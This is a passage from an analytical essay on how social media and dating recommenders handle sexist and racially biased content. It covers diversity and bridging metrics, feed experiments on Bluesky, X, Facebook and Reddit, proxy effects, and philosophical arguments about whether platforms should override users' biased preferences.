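Here *q*⁺ and *p*⁺ are the numbers of mentions of people from a protected group, in the recommendations and in everything available, and *q*⁻ and *p*⁻ are the same counts for everyone else. A score of 1 means that the recommendations mention the two groups in the same proportion as the available items do, and a higher score means that they mention the protected group proportionally more. Suppose the available clips mention Muslims 100 times and other people 900 times, while one user's feed mentions Muslims 10 times and others 30 times. The score is 0.10 ÷ 0.033 = 3, which suggests a very inclusive feed, but it would be the same if all ten mentions were insults. Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that their measure counts negative mentions too.

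They also measure how emotional the content is. The deliberative view favours calm items, so a system built on it would tend to move shouted rants down, but not a soft-spoken lecture arguing that women are inferior, which Owen might well prefer. Scores like these only make sense in light of a purpose. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) says of a later family of such measures that neither end of the scale is inherently good or bad.

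### Bridging-based ranking

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other. *Bridging Systems*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrasts this with exposure diversity, which means showing people items from sources they don't normally see. According to the essay, exposure diversity may not reliably improve relations between groups, since indiscriminately showing people posts from an out-group may make relations worse.

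According to *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), perhaps the simplest version ranks each item by its approval rate in the group that approves of it least. In the illustration below, all the groups are the same size.

| Clip | Men | Women | Lower rate | Left | Right | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's football | 30% | 40% | 30% | 45% | 25% | 25% |
| Sexist football joke | 66% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 46% | 40% |
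| Rant against women | 60% | 4% | 4% | 30% | 34% | 30% |

If the platform bridges men and women, it ranks the women's football clip first and the rant last. If it bridges left and right, it ranks the joke first and the women's football clip last, because each side includes plenty of men who enjoy the joke and the rant. Most work on bridging concerns political divisions, and a method that rewards agreement between political sides does not protect against a prejudice they share.

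X uses bridging in Community Notes, a feature that lets users add context to misleading posts. As Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, recount, it replaced simple majority rule there in March 2022. The system models each rating of a note roughly as

rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

The average rating is *μ*, and *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is in general. The factors *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The term *i*ₙ is the note's appeal regardless of side, and X shows notes for which it is high. The system infers the sides from past ratings, so people who despise women and people who don't will count as sides only if that split is a main line of disagreement among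 the raters.

Bridging could also hurt people who complain about prejudice. *Community Notes* (2025) reports the criticism that bridging may neglect claims that are contentious but can be checked. A woman referee's accurate account of the abuse she gets might irritate enough men to rank below a clip of a dog on the pitch. A feed of only dog clips would score very well for bridging but would not be diverse.

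The five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested combined several of these ideas. One replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. Another ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, regardless of who approved of them. A third did the same but also ranked insults and attacks on people's identity lower. A fourth added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics. The last, "Challenging Stereotypes", dealt with stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, not of women or ethnic minorities. Only the third ranking directly targeted anything like biased content.

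### Demotion, removal and user controls

Demotion means ranking an item lower without removing it. In the first example of Daniel's feed, multiplying the rant's score by 0.1, the factor from Facebook's test with borderline nudity, would cut it from 2.05 to 0.205, far below the football highlights at 1.20. Demotion reduces biased content directly, but it can make a feed less diverse. If Daniel watches little besides football and rants, demoting the rants will leave him with almost nothing but football.

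Removal takes the clip away from everyone, including people who search for it, people who follow the account, and a woman who wants to answer it. Like demotion, it relies on someone correctly identifying which clips are demeaning. Diversifying by topic doesn't require that judgement, but this also means it can't be relied on to reduce demeaning clips.

User controls leave the decision to the viewer. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting people instruct their feeds in plain language and showing them a summary of what they have engaged with and which perspectives may be missing. It also suggests a "devil's advocate" button that fetches good arguments for another view. Daniel might see from the summary how many rants he has been watching and ask for fewer, though Owen could use the same control to ask for more.

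### Leaving sex or race out of the data

A platform can also withhold group membership, such as gender, from the recommender. Evan Estola, then lead machine learning engineer at Meetup, a site where people find local groups and events, discussed a case for this in 2016. Men on the site showed more interest in technology events than women did. A recommender that learned this would suggest fewer such events to women, fewer women would hear about them and attend, and the new data would make women look even less interested. Estola's team kept gender out of the part of the model where it could start this loop.

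Withholding a fact such as users' sex from the system addresses stereotyped recommendation, but other data can act as proxies for that fact. Suppose that a site has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and that 30% of the men and 10% of the women would click on a coding event. The system has no data on sex, but it does have data on who belongs to a craft group, which includes 60% of the women and 5% of the men. Even if members and non-members of the same sex are equally likely to click on coding events, 11.5% of all members will click, compared with 24.1% of everyone else. The system will therefore recommend coding events less to members, 600 of whom are women and 50 men. A woman who would have loved to learn programming is then less likely to see these events because she belongs to the craft group.

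Deleting craft groups from the data would not solve the problem, because many other habits differ between men and women. Matrix factorisation can also produce proxies that nobody selected because, as De Pasquale and colleagues explain, it absorbs any imbalances in users' behaviour. To check for this, a company has to compare what it shows men and women, so it needs to know users' sex while keeping it out of the ranking. The Dutch staff in *Diversity of What?* said that data on people's backgrounds is often missing and that collecting it threatens privacy.

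If the app ignored users' sex, it might not show a new user the fight videos and contemptuous dating advice it would otherwise offer him for being a young man. Daniel would still get the rants, because the app recommends those based on what he watches.

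## What happens when feeds are diversified

Diversifying Daniel's feed might show him fewer rants without improving his opinion of women, or it might make him enjoy the app less and open it less often. Researchers have tested new rankings on real platforms and measured exposure, attitudes, enjoyment and time spent, but nearly always for political posts rather than sexist or racist ones.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

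Bluesky is a social network that looks much like X but lets outsiders build feeds for its users. William Brady and colleagues used this feature in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), published in *Nature*. They recruited 2,000 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election.

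One feed was chronological, and another ranked posts by predicted engagement, as the big platforms do. The researchers designed the third, which they called "diversified extremity", to reduce the influence of the most extreme users. It started with the engagement ranking and reordered only the political posts. It demoted posts that software classed as toxic, promoted posts that software classed as constructive, and demoted accounts that had posted more than five times in a day.

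The engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. The diversified feed consistently showed less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed. The absolute differences may have been small. In a simulation before the experiment, 4.3% of posts in the engagement feed were toxic, compared with 2.8% in the diversified feed and 2.9% of all Bluesky posts.

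After the election, users with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed, and weekly logins did not differ significantly between the three groups. What people posted, liked or shared did not change significantly either. But reactions to this sort of content were rare, so for most kinds of content the data rule out only drops of more than about 50% to 70% and rises of more than about 100% to 175%. The study could have missed an effect that made people a third less likely to share hostile posts.

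The feeds did affect what users believed about one another. People with the engagement feed underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic political posts, and the diversified feed made these estimates more accurate. If sexism works the same way, a feed full of rants could lead Daniel to underestimate how much other people mind them, even if his own opinion of women stays the same.

These results are weak evidence for the effects of diversity itself. The published peer reviews show that Brady and colleagues first planned to reserve at least a quarter of the political posts for the other side. They dropped the quota after a referee questioned it, partly because posts from opponents might backfire and partly because Bluesky leans left and has few conservative posts. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* says that the algorithm did not select a range of political views.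 It also quotes Brady as saying that the team made no top-down decision about content, which is hard to reconcile with demoting toxic posts. The final feed made three changes at once, and no group received just one of them, so demoting toxic posts could explain the whole fall in toxicity.

The three changes also interfered with each other. Although the diversified feed promoted constructive posts, it showed fewer of them than the engagement feed did. Brady and colleagues offer two reasons. About 10% of constructive posts also expressed moral outrage, which raised them in the engagement ranking. The frequent posters whom the new feed demoted also wrote more constructively than other users on average, even though they produced a disproportionate share of the toxic posts. A similar limit on Daniel's app would affect both a man who uploads ten rants a day and a woman who uploads six match reports.

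The experiment provides even less evidence about openly biased content, because the researchers filtered out hate speech before building any of the feeds. Their toxicity measure also detects rudeness more than prejudice. One post it classed as toxic came from someone swearing with delight at improvements to design software. A sexist football joke would have kept its place in the feed unless the researchers' software recognised it as being about politics or a social issue.

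### Five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X

Stray and colleagues' six-month experiment allows a closer comparison because each group of participants received a different ranking. It covered 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' own rankings. The table shows how each new ranking changed hostility between the parties, users' reports of their experiences on the platforms, and minutes spent per day. Hostility and experience are in standard deviations (SD), and an asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

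| Ranking | Party hostility | Experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote bridging posts | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Promote bridging posts, demote toxic ones | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add news | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

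Diverse Approval, which brought in political posts that both parties should like, comes closest to bridging in the strict sense, and it had the smallest effect on hostility. The method, rather than the idea, may be the reason. The language model, rather than actual Republicans and Democrats, scored each post from 1 to 5 on behalf of each party. Posts needed at least a 3 from both, and nobody systematically checked the scores.

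Promoting compassionate and well-reasoned posts clearly reduced hostility only when the ranking also demoted insults and outrage. However, the bridging rankings with and without demotion did not differ significantly, so the reduction can't be confidently attributed to demotion. Adding news from credible outlets reduced hostility just as much without demoting anything.

All these effects are small. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, compared with an average gap of about 40. That change falls just short of significance at the 5% level, although the change in a broader hostility index, which also covers how comfortable people are having friends in each party, is significant. People also seem to have cooled toward their own party about as much as they warmed to the other, although neither shift is significant by itself. A similar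 index for sexism would improve if Daniel came to think less of men, even if he treated women no better.

Users reported worse experiences with the news and stereotype rankings in a survey that asked whether they had recently made a meaningful connection on the platform, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen something bad for the world. Stray and colleagues suggest this is because negative news is upsetting, posts that contradict people's expectations are unpleasant, and both rankings brought in posts from accounts the users didn't follow. But Diverse Approval also brought in posts from unfamiliar accounts, with no detectable harm to users' experiences, so those accounts are probably not the main reason.

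The effect on time spent depended on the platform. On X, where participants averaged about three minutes a day on their computers, demoting toxic posts while promoting bridging ones raised the time by about a sixth, and Diverse Approval lowered it by about a sixth. These separate results are safer to rely on than the paper's headline figure, an increase of 0.32 minutes on X across all five rankings. The supplementary tables give the same figure for the two bridging rankings alone, and a simple average of the five separate results is only 0.13 minutes.

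Other experiments suggest that how much engagement a platform loses depends on what it changes. In the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement, so switching the other way would probably reduce it. Targeted changes have been less harmful to engagement. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts on X without significantly changing engagement, and Facebook's likes and comments rose by up to 2% when it demoted borderline nudity.

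Changing what people watch doesn't necessarily change what they think. Muhammed Haroon, who helped design the news ranking, had earlier run a YouTube experiment with other colleagues. They played videos from balanced news outlets in the background so that YouTube's recommender would infer an interest in news. Participants went on to watch more news, but their political attitudes didn't change. The news ranking in the later experiment lowered hostility but didn't improve people's knowledge of the news. The two results may not conflict, because the earlier experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as 0.044 SD.

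### Who bears the cost

A recommender that diversifies a feed has to show its user some things it predicts they will like less. If the prediction is right, the user loses something. Daniel opens the app for football, so replacing half of his football with cookery and chess would make his feed more varied but worse. He would lose much less if the new clips replaced rants he says he can do without.

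Diversification can also show hateful material to people who weren't seeing it before. Suppose an app has 1,000 users who each watch 100 clips a day. Fifty are like Daniel and get 20 rants each, and the other 950 get none. That makes 1,000 rants a day, or 1% of all clips watched. If the platform gives everyone the same average mix, each user gets one rant a day. The total stays the same, but the number of people who see a rant rises from 50 to 1,000, and the 950 new viewers include all the women who had been avoiding rants. Kalra's random feeds in India likewise showed more toxic material to users who had previously seen very little of it.

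A platform can avoid this by diversifying only the feeds that contain many rants. Even then, diversification may harm the people the rants are about. To give Daniel a more varied feed, the app has to show him and men like him more clips by women. Suppose it shows a woman pundit's analysis to 1,000 extra viewers and 2% of them reply with abuse. She gets 20 abusive replies along with the larger audience, and an app that counts replies as interest may then show her clips to more viewers of the same kind. The experiments on Bluesky and by Stray and colleagues measured effects on viewers, not on the people whose posts the new rankings promoted.

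Reducing hostility between two groups can also harm a third. The language model's instructions for Challenging Stereotypes included examples of surprising posts to look for, such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for African Americans and a well-known liberal doubting the benefits of immigration. Neither position has to demean anyone, but a ranking that favors agreement across party lines won't necessarily detect when that agreement demeans a third group.

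### Backlash from opposing views

Some evidence supports the worry that made Brady and colleagues cautious about showing people their opponents' posts. In a 2018 experiment, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Republicans and Democrats on Twitter to follow a bot that retweeted politicians and commentators from the other side for a month. Republicans became more conservative, and Democrats became slightly more liberal, though the Democrats' shift was small enough to be due to chance.

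Later experiments have been more encouraging. Stray and colleagues cite one by Levy, who asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets with opposing political views. The gap between users' warmth toward their own party and toward the other party fell by about one degree. None of the five rankings in the table increased hostility either, and their margins of error allow for an average increase of at most about 0.025 SD.

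These results don't refute Bail's. His team measured opinions on policy, while the later experiments measured feelings about the other party, and people might harden their positions yet dislike their opponents a little less. The studies also used different material. Challenging Stereotypes screened out strongly partisan posts and outrage bait, and a thoughtful article from the other side may provoke less resistance than a month of posts by its politicians. A minority can also react badly without this showing in the average.

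The same choice of material would apply to Daniel's app. It could follow each rant with a clip explaining why the rant is sexist, or it could show him a woman analysing a match. The explanation might entrench his views if he feels accused, whereas the match analysis gives him nothing to argue with. This is speculation, since all of these experiments concerned political parties, but it is a reason to test the two approaches separately instead of calling both diversity.

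### Corrections that wear off

A recommender keeps learning after someone corrects it, and what it learns can undo the correction. The earlier example of maximal marginal relevance shows how. With *λ* set to 0.4, the formula puts the women's football clip in third place, just ahead of a second rant:

women's football: 0.4 × 0.50 − 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.16

second rant: 0.4 × 0.85 − 0.6 × 0.9 = −0.20

The relevance of 0.50 was partly a guess, because the app had seldom shown Daniel anything similar. Suppose he now swipes past several such clips, and the next round of training lowers their relevance to 0.35. The women's football clip then scores −0.22, and the rant returns to third place, even though the correction is still on and *λ* is unchanged. The same happens at any relevance below 0.40.

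The new data could just as easily help. If Daniel watches the clips to the end, their relevance rises and they need less of a boost from the formula. A temporary correction can therefore have a permanent effect if it reveals a taste he had no chance to show in the old feed. If he skips the clips, the platform could still keep a place for them, but it would be filling that place with something it has good evidence he won't watch.

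The browser extension that Stray and colleagues built avoided this problem. It reordered the posts each time a feed loaded, after the platform had selected them, so the platform could not undo the change. The researchers think they measured lasting effects, because industry experience suggests that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. However, their main estimate combines a survey from just before the election with another from January 2025, so it cannot show whether the effect was growing or fading. They also gave the last survey while the extension was still running, so they did not measure what happens after the feed returns to normal.

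Creators would adapt as well. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to do more good than their experiment did, because creators who want an audience would start making the kind of post that the ranking promotes. That seems right for creators who rant only to get views, but those who believe what they say might learn to say it more politely, and a rudeness filter would gradually catch less of it.

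### Controls that users set themselves

The app could let Daniel choose which values his feed should favour, as Farnaz Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let X users do in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. Unlike the rankings that researchers designed, this control doesn't require agreement on what a good feed contains. Users can also lose less relevance, since they decide what to give up.

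Daniel would benefit if he used it, but he has never looked for a setting. Like most participants in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, he uses the app's default feed. A prompt might be enough to change that, as it was for many of the Facebook users whom Braghieri and colleagues asked to choose their news pages again.

Owen would have no reason to ask for fewer rants. If he could adjust values such as caring and dominance, he might turn caring down and dominance up. The control's label would also matter. Few people who agree with the rants think of themselves as prejudiced, so a button marked "less sexism" would probably attract people who already see little of it. Even if Owen asked for a more pleasant feed, he might keep the attacks he agrees with, as Twitter users did when Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by stated preference.

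The field experiments can't show how many users are like Owen. Stray and colleagues had to contact more than 250,000 people to find their 9,386 participants, and people who agree to let researchers rearrange their feeds may be unusually open to the change.

User controls might do the most for the people whom biased content targets. A woman who is tired of Owen's rants could remove them from her own feed without waiting for him to change his mind or for the platform to decide what he should see. Her controls wouldn't change his feed or what he posts about her.

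## Whether a recommender should override biased preferences

Owen wants the rants, has thought about it, and breaks no law by watching them. People who think a platform should therefore leave his feed alone usually reason like this:

1. Adults may choose any lawful content.
2. A recommender should be neutral between its users' tastes.
3. Changing a feed because its user has bad taste is paternalistic.
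4. The platform should therefore keep serving the taste.

### The freedom to choose

John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others, and that their own good is not a sufficient reason. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, treats this as the classic statement of the liberal view. Few people would deny that this view gives Owen the freedom to watch what he likes.

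But Owen's freedom to watch something doesn't oblige anyone to recommend it. A bookshop doesn't wrong him by leaving a lawful book off the front table if he can still order it. Demoting the rants, unlike removing them, leaves him free in the same way, because he can still search for them and follow the men who make them. A clip that nobody recommends may find almost no audience among millions of others, but that is mostly a loss to its creator, since Owen knows what he is looking for.

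### Neutrality between tastes

In *Algorithmic neutrality*, Phillips-Brown (2023) quotes the heads of Google, Meta and X promising neutrality. On Phillips-Brown's definition, a system is neutral only if no value outside its aim affects its results. A photocopier's aim is to copy, so one that won't copy banknotes isn't neutral. Nor is a search engine that favours its owner's products, because its aim is to return relevant pages.

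Phillips-Brown argues that search engines cannot meet this standard. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane". One page explains in detail how hurricanes form but discusses only an obscure storm, while another is brief but covers Hurricane Katrina. The first is more informative and the second is about something better known, but relevance doesn't determine how much each quality should count. The search engine still has to put one page on top, so its ranking must depend on some other value.

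Recommenders have the same problem. Suppose the aim of Daniel's app is to show him what he wants. In the earlier scoring example, football was ahead on likes, and the rant was ahead on replies and watching. That aim doesn't determine how many likes a reply is worth. A user's purpose can sometimes settle such questions, as Phillips-Brown accepts, but not when the user is merely curious. Daniel on the bus has even less of a purpose than that.

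A platform could avoid the problem by adopting a single measurable aim, such as minutes watched. It might then be neutral in Phillips-Brown's sense, but it would still favour the tastes that kept people watching longest. Phillips-Brown concludes that neutrality is neither good nor bad in itself. For example, some photocopiers are designed not to copy banknotes, and few people would want them to be more neutral in this respect.

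Stinson challenges neutrality on more technical grounds. Collaborative filtering has a popularity bias. Someone who shares a user's tastes has probably also bought a bestseller, so a reader interested only in medieval Persian medicine may still be recommended *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*. It also has a homogenising bias, so the range of items it recommends across all users narrows over time. Stinson argues that these biases mainly harm people with unusual tastes, many of whom belong to minorities. For example, Jewish users complain about recommendations for Christmas films, and a hair salon owner struggled to get her business to appear on Yelp in searches for terms such as "African American" and "relaxer". These examples are anecdotal. One study that Stinson cites found that recommenders served some age groups better than others and one sex better than the other, but the larger groups were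 not always served better.

Defenders of the current system can reply that an imperfectly neutral recommender may still be better than a company's moral judgement. A popularity bias doesn't depend on what anyone at the company thinks of Owen, and a company free to favour good content may favour itself. Phillips-Brown gives the example of Foundem, a British price-comparison site that fell from Google's top three results to the 70s when Google changed its algorithm in June 2006, though it stayed near the top on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines. The European Union later fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service over rivals, including Foundem.

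That is a good reason to distrust a company that ranks content by its own view of which tastes are decent, but it doesn't justify leaving the ranking as it is. Engineers can correct a popularity bias without judging the content, for instance by giving popular items less weight. Stinson describes a method that made recommendations more diverse, without making them less accurate, by drawing on a more varied set of similar users. Someone at the company also has to decide how much a reply counts in the ranking, whether or not they see that as a moral judgement.

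### When changing a feed is paternalistic

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices, against their wishes, for their own good. Showing Daniel fewer rants isn't against his wishes, because he has said he would rather have football. If a platform demotes rants because some viewers go on to abuse women referees, it acts for the referees' good, not the viewers'. The charge of paternalism fits best when a platform hides rants from Owen to make him a better man.

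*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) proposes a recommender that guides users toward content that enriches them, and denies that this is paternalistic. It argues that each user has two selves, one tempted and one with longer-term goals, and that any recommender has to serve one or the other. The paper suggests that platforms could let users choose between this system and an engagement-based one, and predicts that they would always choose the enriching one. This prediction assumes that the self with longer-term goals makes the choice, but some users may sign up while tempted. Offering the choice is still a good idea whatever users pick, because they have little reason to complain of paternalism if they chose the system themselves.

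The risk is that a company will decide what a user's better self wants without asking the user. The economist John Harsanyi, in an essay in Sen and Williams (1982), *Utilitarianism and beyond*, contrasts people's revealed preferences with their true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned with the greatest care. A company might say that Owen would stop wanting the rants if he knew the facts about women, so hiding the rants serves his true preference. But Harsanyi acknowledges that we often lack reliable information about people's true preferences, and Owen, who has read the counter-arguments, disagrees with the company. Even if the company is right, overruling him for his own good would be paternalistic.

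### Preferences with no claim to satisfaction

Some people who favour intervening would accept all this but argue that Owen's preference doesn't deserve to be satisfied, because it is a preference to deny women equal standing. The philosophers who developed this idea were mostly discussing utilitarianism, one common form of which says that the best policy is the one that best satisfies people's preferences.

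Chang recounts Bernard Williams's objection to this theory, that adding up everyone's satisfaction could favour driving out a small minority if a large majority despises it. R. M. Hare replied that in real life, bigots' desires are never intense enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. Chang answers that they needn't be intense if there are enough bigots. Suppose a clip humiliating a woman gives each viewer 1 unit of pleasure and causes her 500 units of suffering. The clip does more harm than good with 400 viewers, but the theory would justify it with 600, and a recommender can find the extra 200 in seconds.

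Harsanyi, a utilitarian, avoided this result by refusing to count antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that our duties to other people rest on goodwill, and that goodwill toward one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another out of spite. J. J. C. Smart, another utilitarian, disagreed, holding that no pleasure is bad in itself and that sadism repels us because sadists do harm. If Owen watched the rants alone and treated women well, Smart would have no reason to discount his enjoyment. Owen might also believe, without malice, that women are happier when they obey men, a demeaning view that Harsanyi's list doesn't clearly cover.

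Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. In Dworkin's example, a white applicant to a law school that excludes black students might favour the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. Dworkin argued that only personal preferences should count, because otherwise people's prospects depend on how much others respect or like them, and people who are widely despised lose out twice.

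Dworkin called counting external preferences double counting. H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving them out is undercounting, because it ignores something people want. Chang agrees that the term "double counting" assumes what Dworkin needs to prove, but keeps the distinction between personal and external preferences because external preferences conflict with the equal concern for everyone that made utilitarianism attractive.

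This distinction may not count against Owen. His wish to watch rants concerns what he sees on his own phone, so it looks like a personal preference. Dworkin would also have excluded personal preferences that grow out of external ones, which might include Owen's. Chang thinks this goes too far, because it would discount the satisfaction that environmentalists take in recycling. On Chang's version, Owen's wish to watch rants counts, but a wish for other people to see fewer women pundits does not.

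A recommender makes personal and external preferences hard to separate, because what Owen watches and skips also affects what strangers see. His personal choices therefore affect other people much as an external preference would, though he never asked for that. A woman pundit's reach then depends partly on how much viewers like Owen respect women, the kind of result that worried Dworkin.

A possible remedy comes from Robert Goodin's idea of laundering preferences. He distinguishes output filters, which block certain results, from input filters, which keep certain preferences out of the calculation. On Daniel's app, removing a rant would be an output filter. With an input filter, Owen could still watch the rant, but the system wouldn't use his viewing to decide what anyone else sees.

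Goodin tries to justify such filters with people's own preferences wherever possible. Some people wish they didn't have a certain desire, and others would give up meddling in their neighbours' lives if the neighbours did the same. This justification works for Daniel but not for Owen, who has no such wish and may not want such a bargain. To launder Owen's preferences, Goodin has to rely on something like Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill, which may be a good argument but no longer starts from what Owen wants.

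All three proposals concern what should count in decisions made for a whole society. If they are right, a platform does Owen no wrong by ignoring his taste for rants. But it is obliged to ignore that taste only if there is also a positive reason to change his feed.

### Reflective wishes, harm and the public sphere

A platform could have three reasons to override users' biased preferences: to give users what they would choose on reflection, to prevent harm to other people, or to support a healthy public sphere, the shared space in which citizens learn about and discuss public matters. Each reason supports a different remedy.

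| Reason | Remedy | Daniel's feed | Owen's feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's reflective wishes | User controls, and ranking by what users say they want | Fewer rants | No change |
| Harm to others | Demoting harmful clips, and not using views of them to choose what strangers see | Fewer rants | Fewer rants |
| A healthy public sphere | A wider range of people and views in everyone's feed | More women pundits, perhaps as many rants | More women pundits, perhaps as many rants |

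Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, defends the appeal to reflective wishes using Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which we simply have, and second-order desires, which concern the desires we want to have. Brown's example is a lawyer who took up law to please her parents but deep down wants to be a painter. Brown argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires because they rely on behaviour that reveals little about those desires. Brown's remedy is to give users more control and better explanations. Without an explanation, people may draw false conclusions about themselves. Daniel, for example, might conclude from his feed that he dislikes women.

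Brown grants that people form some reflective wishes only when someone asks, as the lawyer might when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. A prompt asking Daniel whether he wants fewer rants could therefore help create the wish it appears to record. This gives the platform a reason to word the prompt carefully, and perhaps to ask again later.

The appeal to harm concerns other people's good, so it is not paternalistic, but it requires evidence of harm. There is little evidence that recommended clips make viewers more sexist. A platform has a stronger case when the harm is direct, such as when viewers send threats to a woman after watching a clip about her. The appeal to harm therefore gives more support to acting against clips that set off abuse than to acting against every sexist joke.

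*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) argues that a recommender can't learn society's shared values from clicks, because people rarely express those values in individual choices. Each user might click on an argument because it is entertaining, and together they could end up with a public debate that most of them would have rejected beforehand. This is a reason for changing everyone's feed, including the feeds of people who never watch rants, but not for demoting rants in particular.

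Only the appeal to reflective wishes lets a platform answer the charge of paternalism by citing what the user wants. It can remind Daniel that he asked for fewer rants. If it demotes rants in Owen's feed to protect women from abuse, it has to tell him that the change isn't for his sake. If it adds women pundits for the good of public debate, it can say that most users would approve, though Owen may not.

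### Who decides what counts as biased

To demote biased content, a platform must identify it, and any method will make mistakes. Suppose that 1% of all clips demean women, and that software catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 clips, it flags 900 correctly and 1,980 wrongly, so more than two thirds of the flagged clips are harmless. In Daniel's feed, where 20% of the clips are rants, the same software flags 180 clips correctly and 16 wrongly out of every 1,000. If a platform acts only on feeds already full of rants, a smaller share of the clips it flags will therefore be harmless than if it applies the software everywhere.

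People disagree about what the label "misogynist" should cover, and better software wouldn't settle that. Some believe it is immoral for women to perform certain roles. Larry Alexander, whom Chang cites, observes that this belief need not imply that women are worth less than men, though Alexander still considers the belief immoral. If a platform labels such views misogynist, it will change religious conservatives' feeds more than liberals'. If it doesn't, many women will think it is excusing contempt. A narrower definition covering only insults, threats and claims that women are inferior would leave more room for political and religious argument, but it would miss politely expressed contempt.

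Whether a recommender should demote offensive speech also depends on context. A comedian who plays a sexist pundit in order to ridicule him has to say sexist things. A woman reading out the abuse she has received repeats her abusers' words, and members of a minority may use a slur among themselves that would be an insult from anyone else. Software that looks only at the words would demote all of these, including speech by the people it is supposed to protect. Knowing the comedian's intention isn't enough either, because some viewers may enjoy the sexism rather than the ridicule.

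A company has commercial interests, and free speech law limits what many governments may do. The groups that biased content targets know most about how it affects them, but their members disagree. The problem is much easier if users decide for themselves. Daniel can ask for fewer clips like the one he has just seen, and nobody else has to agree that it was sexist. But if the aim is to prevent harm, someone must decide on other people's behalf. The platform should then publish its definition of biased content, let creators appeal, and demote clips instead of removing them where it can, so that its mistakes do less damage.

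### A dating app that learns racial preferences

On dating apps, users' choices can disfavour a racial group even when nothing on the screen demeans anyone. *Dating Through the Filters* (Nader, 2021) describes complaints from users of the dating app Coffee Meets Bagel who had stated no ethnic preference but were shown only members of their own ethnic group. The developers explained that, according to their data, people who say they have no preference still tend to prefer their own group.

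The same system can hide people from users who would have liked them. Suppose 100 white men state no preference, and 30 of them would gladly date a black woman. If the app learns the group's average behaviour and shows none of them any black women, it is wrong about those 30. The women lose 30 possible partners because of what the other 70 men tend to do.

One view is that the app should predict attraction as accurately as possible. Nader notes that people don't usually blame one another for preferring a certain hair colour, and that desire seems deeply personal. But the philosopher Xiaofei Liu argues that rejecting a whole race wrongly assumes that all its members look a certain way. Bedi argues in *Sexual Racism* that the opportunity for a romantic relationship is a matter of justice, and that ranking partners in ways that reinforce racial hierarchy or stereotypes is unjust.

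In *Debiasing Desire*, Hutson, Taft and colleagues (2018) want dating apps to reduce such bias through their design "without overriding users' decisional autonomy". According to Lefkowitz (2018), their proposals include letting people describe themselves in categories other than race, posting inclusive messages and writing algorithms that don't discriminate. But Global Dating Insights, a trade news site, quotes the paper as encouraging apps to "consciously and purposefully intervene" in users' intimate decisions. These statements are compatible if the app changes only whom people see and leaves them free to say no. Nader favours another of the paper's suggestions, mixing some random profiles into the recommendations.

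Changes like these might not have much effect. Ionescu, Hannák and Joseph (2021), in *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms*, simulated a dating site whose users belong to one of two races and whose preferences shift as they meet people. Several proposed changes reduced users' tendency to form long-term relationships within their own race, by up to 10%. The results depended on assumptions about the surrounding society, and the changes that worked tended to conflict with the platform's profits. A simulation can't show how real people would react, but this one suggests that an app's design is only part of the cause.

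Showing a mix of people to a user who states no preference is easy to justify, because it fits what the user said and is fairer to those whom the app would otherwise hide. A user who sets a racial filter is a harder case. A white man might use it to exclude black women, while a black woman might use it to find a partner who shares her experience of racism. Ionescu and colleagues stress that members of oppressed groups in particular can have good reasons to want a partner of their own race. Global Dating Insights similarly says that encouraging a conservative Jewish user to date outside the religion would be inappropriate. An app can't tell people's motives from a filter setting, and removing the filter would affect all of these users and show some people to others who are sure to reject them. The app therefore has good reason to stop guessing users' racial preferences from the behaviour of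 others, but less reason to ignore the preferences users state.

### A researcher, a teenager and a fan of sexist comedy

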